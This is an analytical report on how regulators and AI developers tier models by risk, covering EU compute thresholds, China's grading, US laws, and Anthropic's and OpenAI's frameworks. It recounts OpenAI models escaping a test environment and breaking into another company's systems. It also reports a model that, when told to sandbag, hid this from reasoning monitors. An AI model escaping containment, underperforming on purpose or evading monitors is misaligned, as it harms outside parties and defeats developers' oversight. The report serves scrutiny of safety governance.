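A threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, which leaves time to prepare safeguards. An inspector can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. A model might hide an ability during a test, but it can't change how much computing went into its training. Models trained with more computing have also generally been more capable, and small developers won't cross the threshold by accident because that much computing costs more than they can spend.

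The main objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every h months, then an ability that once took 10^25 operations takes, t months later,

10^25 ÷ 2^(t/h).

Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given set of capabilities halves every 12 months. Capabilities that took 10^25 operations when the EU AI Act became law in August 2024 would take only a quarter as many by August 2026, well below the Act's threshold. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over the threshold, much as inflation pushes banks over fixed dollar thresholds. The Commission might therefore want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable and lower it to keep up with efficiency, but it can't do both with a single number.

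The line also does not count computing time spent when people use a model. Many models give better answers to hard problems if they work on them for longer, and none of that extra work counts as training. One company could run a model for a minute per question and another could run the same model for a day per question, and the model would have the same rating despite very different results.

These objections are strongest if the threshold is supposed to measure danger. They matter less if it only decides which models to examine first, because the provider of a harmless model above it can then get the model out of the tier by rebutting the classification. Dangerous models below the threshold are the bigger problem, because their providers don't have to notify the Commission under this rule. Officials have to learn about them some other way, as with the chemical plants that never filed a form.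 A lower threshold for notification alone, perhaps at 10^24 operations, would bring more of these models to the Commission's attention without imposing the more demanding duties on all of them.

The European Commission can change the boundary between tiers without a new law. The European Union renewed the details of this power in the omnibus. Either Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Testers have found some AI capabilities doubling every five to eight months, so they could advance a good part of the way to doubling during the objection period alone.

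### China's five levels

China has graded computer systems since 2007 under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. A system's level depends on what its failure would damage and how badly. For example, a system is at level 3 if its failure would seriously harm public order, and at level 5 if its failure would do particularly serious harm to national security.

At first, operators chose most of the levels themselves. They had to file systems at level 2 or above with the police, who could tell them to regrade a system. Expert review was compulsory only for systems proposed for level 4 or 5. A 2020 national standard extended this review to every system the operator provisionally puts at level 2 or above. The ministry responsible for the operator's industry, if there is one, then approves the level before the police check the filing.

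This check is stricter than the EU's, which doesn't require anyone to approve an exemption, but the operator organises the expert review itself. Experts can correct a system graded 2 that should be 3, but because level 1 needs no review, they don't see systems graded 1 that should be 2.

In 2025 the Ministry of Public Security ordered operators nationwide to renew the filings of all systems at level 2 or above between March 8 and November 30, according to the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Operators also had to report what data their systems held and where it went. Those with systems at level 3 or above must now send the police and their industry's regulator a protection plan every year.

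The assessment of safeguards changed too. *网络安全 2026* (2026), from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, describes how three verdicts (compliant, basically compliant or non-compliant) replaced the old score out of 100. NSFOCUS sees this as a move from paper compliance to active defence. A single major risk now prevents a system from passing as fully compliant, even if it scores above 90 percent. The assessment covers how well a system meets the demands of its level but doesn't test whether the level is right.

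When the US Department of Homeland Security re-rated chemical plants, it included those outside its tiers and found that 889 of them belonged in one. China's update began at level 2, so it was less likely to find systems wrongly left at the lowest level. It is unclear how many systems changed level. There appears to be no public audit of the grades' accuracy before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much difference expert review has made.

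### The draft standard for AI applications

In July 2026 a Chinese standards committee published a draft method for grading AI applications. According to China Briefing, a business publication, developers and operators would look at where an application works, what task it does, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and choose one of five levels, from low to extraordinarily major. The strictest result would set the level for the whole application.

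A hospital chatbot that answers questions about parking would presumably be at the lowest level. If the hospital also let it recommend drug doses, that one task could raise the level of the whole application. The level could also rise if the developer installed a more capable model, even if the task stayed the same. The EU rates systems by intended purpose, so it could easily miss that kind of change.

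Counting likelihood as well as severity creates the same difficulty as in the chemical plant programme. If the application was given a lower level because a pharmacist checks every dose, the hospital might decide it no longer needs the pharmacist.

China Briefing advises companies to design their products for a target tier, because changing a finished product to lower its tier would cost far more. Designing for a tier could make products safer if companies leave out risky functions, but it could also lead them to split one application into several that each stay in a low tier, as power companies could do with the control systems of large plants.

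Such standards are usually voluntary, but Chinese regulators often use them to judge whether a company has obeyed binding laws. The committee is taking comments until September 13, 2027, 14 months after publication. If capabilities double every six months, they would grow about fivefold over those 14 months, so the committee may have to revise its descriptions of capability before anyone uses them.

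### Outside checks in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, even if the developer started from another company's model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains whether they use outsiders to assess risks and how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

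New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, equal to 0.2 percent of the smallest such developer's annual revenue. In both states developers still rate their own models. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, though they may lack the test results needed to dispute a rating.

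Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027. A voluntary federal arrangement may bring in auditors sooner. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what those standards require.

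The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat gives reason to doubt auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays. AI auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than emissions testers do, but they would have only a few potential clients, all very large, and so would be more reluctant to offend any of them. An auditor could also confirm that a company followed every step of its framework and still miss that it had put a model in too low a tier. To catch that mistake, the auditor would have to repeat some of the capability tests.

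## Anthropic's safety levels: a threshold that tests could not settle

The frameworks that California and New York now require from AI developers began as voluntary policies. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to what its models could do. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the policy was the first of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic moved a model up a tier without knowing whether it belonged there. Nine months later the company rewrote the upper part of the scheme.

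### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, where each level requires stricter containment than the one before. Each AI Safety Level combined deployment safeguards, which make a model hard to misuse, with security safeguards, which make it hard to steal. Both matter because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it without the company's restrictions.

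All of Anthropic's models were at level 2 until May 2025. The company trained them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 security had to withstand skilled attackers other than states. The main deployment safeguard at level 3 is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

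The policy's if-then rule required Anthropic to apply the next level's safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. In 2009, Michael Assante had similarly asked electricity companies to assume that an asset was critical until they had shown otherwise.

Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to say what safeguards a model several generations away would need. It promised to define each level by the time it reached the one below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

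### Claude Opus 4

A model crossed the level 3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic began preparing before any model needed the new safeguards. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them but that the company's next models might.

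Nobody can test this threshold directly, since that would mean asking amateurs to build a weapon. Anthropic used proxy tasks that stand in for parts of the work. Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model at the time, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of them, but better scores on these tasks don't show that a beginner could complete all of the work. Anthropic could not establish or rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, so it released the model under level 3 on May 22, 2025. It kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at level 2.

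A precautionary rating like this makes sense when

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the model has passed the threshold, H is the harm the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C is what they cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that H is $10 billion and the safeguards cost $20 million. They are then worth having if p is above 0.2 percent, and the testers hardly need to know more. If the next level's safeguards meant a long pause that cost $5 billion, p would have to exceed 50 percent, and a test that left it anywhere between 10 and 90 percent would be no help. The same uncertainty that barely mattered at level 3 could therefore paralyse a decision about level 4. A company that counted only its own losses would also use a much smaller H, because most victims of a biological attack would be neither its customers nor its shareholders.

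Anthropic had the safeguards ready when it released the model, whereas the FAA still lacked some of its high-tier controls more than eight years after re-rating its air traffic systems. But in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of those safeguards, its classifiers, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Because of the gap, the company raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons for that period, though only to "low".

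### A change to the security standard eight days earlier

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened its standard just before it had to meet it. They also objected to the wording. "Sophisticated" seemed to cover any employee with access to the systems that process model weights, and outsiders could not tell how many employees that was. One critic thought it could be hundreds of people, some of them at other companies.

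Anthropic replied in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that the danger at level 3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model, so theft by employees did not affect the risk much.

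The first half of that reply is weaker than it looks, because an insider who stole the weights could publish them and give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic couldn't recall a published model, whereas it can block a jailbreak once it finds one. The second half may well be right, but it depends on how many employees had that access, which is what the critics were asking.

The critics also pointed out that Anthropic had reached level 3 without defining level 4, contrary to its original promise. Anthropic's side replied that the thresholds above level 3 were in the policy and that testers had checked Opus 4 against both. The critics answered that Anthropic had promised to define the tests before training a level 3 model. Both sides were largely correct, since Anthropic had described the abilities that would call for more than level 3 but had never settled which safeguards they would require.

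### Quick tests and slow trials

In February 2026 Anthropic reviewed how the policy had worked. It thought the rule had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, and that level 3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The thresholds had worked less well, because the company could not tell whether models that had come close to them had crossed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's main example of a threshold that tests could not settle was biological weapons. Claude models now passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly. When a model fails such a test, the company has a good argument that the risk is low. Passing is much weaker evidence that the risk is high, because someone who can answer every question about growing a virus may still be unable to grow one. So these results could not justify either a low or a high risk rating.

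Anthropic therefore supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the result was still ambiguous. One difficulty with such trials is that they need many participants. Suppose ten volunteers attempt a procedure with a model's help and ten without, and five of the first group succeed but only two of the second. Even if the model made no difference, seven successes spread at random would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in six. With forty people in each group and the same success rates, this would happen less than one time in a hundred. But it takes much longer to recruit and supervise eighty volunteers than twenty, and by the time such studies finished, Anthropic had more powerful models, so the results were out of date.

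A finished trial of an older model is still useful if the model gave beginners a lot of help, because a stronger model probably would too. If the older model gave none, the trial wouldn't show that its successor was safe.

The thresholds for AI research raised a similar difficulty. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

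When test results were ambiguous, Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards to its own models. It could not use those results to persuade other companies or governments to do the same, which had been one purpose of the policy. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models reached the upper levels, because a single company could not implement some of the safeguards required there. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard, SL5, for defending against the most capable state attackers, and considers it impossible to meet at present.

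### Version 3.0 and its successors

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic no longer promised a list of safeguards for each future level, an approach it had come to regard as too rigid. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
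|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as level 3 | show that individuals and small teams can't use the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | apply such protections to more uses and advise governments on specific threats | show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security against theft by states |
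| Has enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage | report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | show that the models will not commit such sabotage |
| Automates AI research or greatly speeds it up | log and analyse all critical development work, research better security, test the models' behaviour | show that neither states, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

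Under the third column, developers are expected to make a strong argument rather than use a particular set of controls. This lets the safeguards improve with the technology, but experts can disagree far more easily about whether an argument is strong than about whether a classifier is running. Anthropic acknowledged this and thought outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

The new policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly available model and some that only employees use. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

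Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has passed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information an outside expert would need. The company decides whether the model has passed the threshold. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that too much is missing. Reviewers may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for work. These rules remove part of the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

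A separate set of commitments depends on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more than Anthropic's own, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily wait. These commitments don't cover what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

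Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold. In April, version 3.2 let the trust ask for an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of weapons. Version 3.4 changed the AI research threshold again and limited the unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions.

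### Honesty about limits, or a looser promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language. thezvi criticized the change in a blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions.

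The old promise was less firm than many readers thought. In 2023 it allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point out that, from the second version on, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding. The old policy began with strict safeguards and allowed exceptions, while the new one begins with modest safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Both could lead to the same result, but the old policy would have required Anthropic to justify each exception in public.

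Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone falls behind, leaving the developers with the weakest safeguards to set the pace of development. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to think it was better than the alternatives. In their view, Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had honoured the promise, while keeping the promise but using the footnote would have given it a reason to play down how much its models added to the danger. They thought it better for Anthropic to drop a promise it would not keep and publish more about the risks.

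A further argument for the new policy is that it encourages honest ratings. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had passed a high threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. In terms of the under-rating inequality, C > p × F, the new policy reduces C, the saving from a low rating. The same reasoning would favour abolishing the safeguards altogether, though ratings would then have no purpose. So the change is worth making only if the extra honesty does more good than the lost safeguards would have done. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, so only future safeguards were lost, some of which it might never have managed to build.

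That defence works better for security against states, which Anthropic couldn't provide alone, than for AI R&D-4. Once a model passed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. This mostly took staff time, and Anthropic was already publishing similar reports on sabotage. Version 3.0 dropped the requirement and replaced AI R&D-4 with the higher of the two old research thresholds, just when it had become hard to rule out that a model had passed AI R&D-4.

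It was one of several changes that came shortly before they mattered.

| Change | What Anthropic changed | What was close |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | dropped the promise to define each level before reaching it | first use of level 3, in May |
| May 14, 2025 | excluded more insiders from level 3 security | release of Opus 4, eight days later |
| February 24, 2026 | removed AI R&D-4 | admission two weeks earlier that it was getting hard to rule out |
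| July 8, 2026 | narrowed the remaining AI research threshold | July 15, when an outside reviewer thought models might have passed it |

One innocent explanation for the pattern is that people notice what is wrong with a definition when they have to apply it, and nobody has to apply it until a model comes close to the threshold. Congress and the Federal Reserve also raised the thresholds for banks while Silicon Valley Bank was approaching them, and they weren't thinking of that one bank. But Anthropic was rewriting rules for itself. If an outside body had to approve any change made within about six months of a threshold, it could have allowed the sensible changes and asked harder questions about the others. Anthropic's policy has its own board approve changes, in consultation with the trust.

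Williams and Freund also wanted more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals. They worry that other companies will copy the looser promises and leave out the Risk Reports.

Anthropic's public safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, have had some effect. One goal was to build a system that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but it compared the system with real attempts outsiders made between April and September, which is a better test than its own opinion.

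### Doubling the pace of research

Either of two developments would meet the AI research threshold in version 3.4. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and is likely to accelerate further.

Progress multiplies, so doubling its speed means squaring the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress makes training nine times as effective, three times from more computing and three times from better methods. At double speed the gain is

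9² = 81

times. The comparison is with the fastest pace Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. The July revision added that overall progress must actually speed up. If AI doubled the contribution of researchers but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the pace where it was, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace doesn't.

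In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR, an independent testing organisation, later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. Outside criticism therefore seems to have led to corrections even though the policy did not require either review.

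Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report. In the policy's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times, compared with 81 times for a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Measurements of research speed are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the rating still depends on judgement even though the threshold includes a number.

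Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified METR's finding, reporting that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. A doubling in speed alone doesn't meet the threshold, because some of it might come from more staff or more computing, and outsiders can't easily judge how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the evidence was missing.

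According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could also have asked for an outside review of the whole August report but had not done so when that report came out.

### A rating based on models that did not exist yet

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier drafts. In October, the company had warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. In early November, it added that this had already happened. The final decision rested on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

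Rating on expectations makes sense when tests are slow. If Anthropic waited for the trend to show up in finished models, the research behind them would already be over. By contrast, the Federal Reserve rated Silicon Valley Bank by an average of past assets, which lagged behind its growth. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to check this one. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when.

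The decision is some evidence that the looser policy made it easier to admit that a threshold had been reached. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company selling shares can be sued if it hides an important risk from investors. It is unclear what the decision requires. Outside review is required once a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold, but Anthropic has not said that any existing model is past it. The commitments to delay development apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

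Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI, including speed limits on AI improving itself, though he still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. A pause in general release keeps new models from the public, but employees could still use them inside the company, and the AI research threshold concerns what models do there.

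## OpenAI's cyber tiers: a model re-rated during development

OpenAI also moved a model to a higher tier in 2026, but it relied on tests rather than a forecast. On August 7 it announced that Astra, a model still in development, might belong in its highest tier for cyber risk. Less than four weeks later it had confirmed the rating, tightened its safeguards and released the model.

### Three risk areas, two tiers

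OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. It covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives a novice real help in making a known weapon | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people |
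| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | attacks well-protected systems without human guidance |
| AI self-improvement | is worth a mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | fully automates AI research |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a broad goal. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Neither criterion includes a number, so raters have to decide how many systems are "many"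 and how much protection makes a target "hardened".

Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified any such safeguards, much as Anthropic had left its upper levels undefined. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap and argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

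A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions.

The framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition may be easy to meet, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra.

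### The first High rating and an argument over its wording

OpenAI had rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High for cybersecurity, but expected its models to reach that tier soon. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. It chose the higher tier as a precaution, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

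Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the High tier required against misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI argued that only a model that could also work independently for long periods needed these safeguards, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

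Both readings have some basis in the text. The list of safeguards for High cyber models includes protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, with no condition about independence. That condition appears next to the list, in the description of the risk. But OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report for the model that this interpretation exempted. It also had no definitive way to measure how long a model could work independently, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

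California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a breach could have led to a fine. OpenAI was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not comment on whether it was investigating.

### From High to possibly Critical

OpenAI kept its newer models in the High tier for the next six months, although they improved a great deal. That spring, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a simulated attack on an undefended company network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had estimated in February that cyber ability would more than double in six months, so a High rating in July could indicate a much more capable model than a High rating in February.

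In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Nolan reported in Fortune on July 25 that several safety experts thought the models had already met the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed with the experts but accepted that the meaning of the phrase "of all severity levels" could be disputed.

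Two weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It also noted that it had rated earlier models, including Sol, as High, but it did not separately mention the unreleased model from July.

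OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold longer.

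OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the system raises its most urgent kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

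These measures were partly a response to the July incident, which a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) had led to the pause. Because of Astra's possible new rating, OpenAI also required monitoring of all Astra's work with tools and paused Astra projects that fell short of the new security standard. If the experts were right that the models in the incident were already Critical, a correct rating would have required precautions that OpenAI took only in response to an accident.

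OpenAI's competitors did not have to bear the same burdens. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

### Why a rating at release comes too late

An AI model can do harm before it is released, when protections built only into the released product don't apply. During training, it may run code and have access to tools and internal networks. During testing, evaluators often switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do. The model may therefore have the fewest restrictions when its developers know least about its abilities. OpenAI has described several incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during external cyber tests with reduced safeguards.

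If training and testing a model takes 16 weeks, and the model is equally likely to cross the Critical threshold at any point, a single rating at the end would come eight weeks late on average. Testing every two weeks would find the change one week late on average, plus the time to run the test. Early versions of a model are usually weak, so a company could save money by starting regular tests only when the model approaches its predecessor's ability.

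OpenAI's framework has no such schedule. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it picks a version to test during development. A forecast that is too low could therefore also delay the rating. The process did work for Astra during development, whereas Boeing did not update its main safety analysis of MCAS after the redesign. The date when Astra first became capable enough to be rated Critical is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the full correction lag.

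### What moved the rating to Critical

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. One of the company's tests had been ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs scripts. Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, so the benchmark was saturated and could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability.

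The model may also have achieved its perfect score partly from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. It also hired Irregular, an outside security firm, to test the model on real software and hardware. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the scores on the two versions of ExploitBench.

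| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5 percent | 100 percent |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | 11.5 percent | 39.0 percent |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 challenges |

Astra's score was 1.3 times Sol's on the old benchmark and 3.4 times Sol's on the new one, so the old one hid much of the difference. With a sample of only twenty flaws, though, the exact ratio could easily be off. The fall from 100 to 39 percent doesn't measure how much memory helped, because the newer flaws may have been harder.

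OpenAI's own experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. In both cases, the model used previously unknown flaws.

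These experiments match the definition of Critical much more closely than the benchmarks do, but it is not obvious that two products count as "many". Irregular found that Astra could also exploit unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that most of its medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

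OpenAI could have cited these results to justify keeping Astra in the High tier. It chose the higher tier, which is some evidence that it was not trying to under-rate the model. It is hard to tell how close the decision was, because OpenAI's discussion of the cyber tests does not say what scores would raise concern, while its discussion of the Critical biology tests does.

### Release two days later

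OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Separate systems also monitored users' requests and the model's actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that this limit would hold back some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

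OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had become a less dependable safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it reveals in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the monitors often failed to notice. This casts little doubt on the Critical cyber rating, since Astra had shown the ability. It matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High and a hidden ability could have lowered the rating. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hid any ability from its raters.

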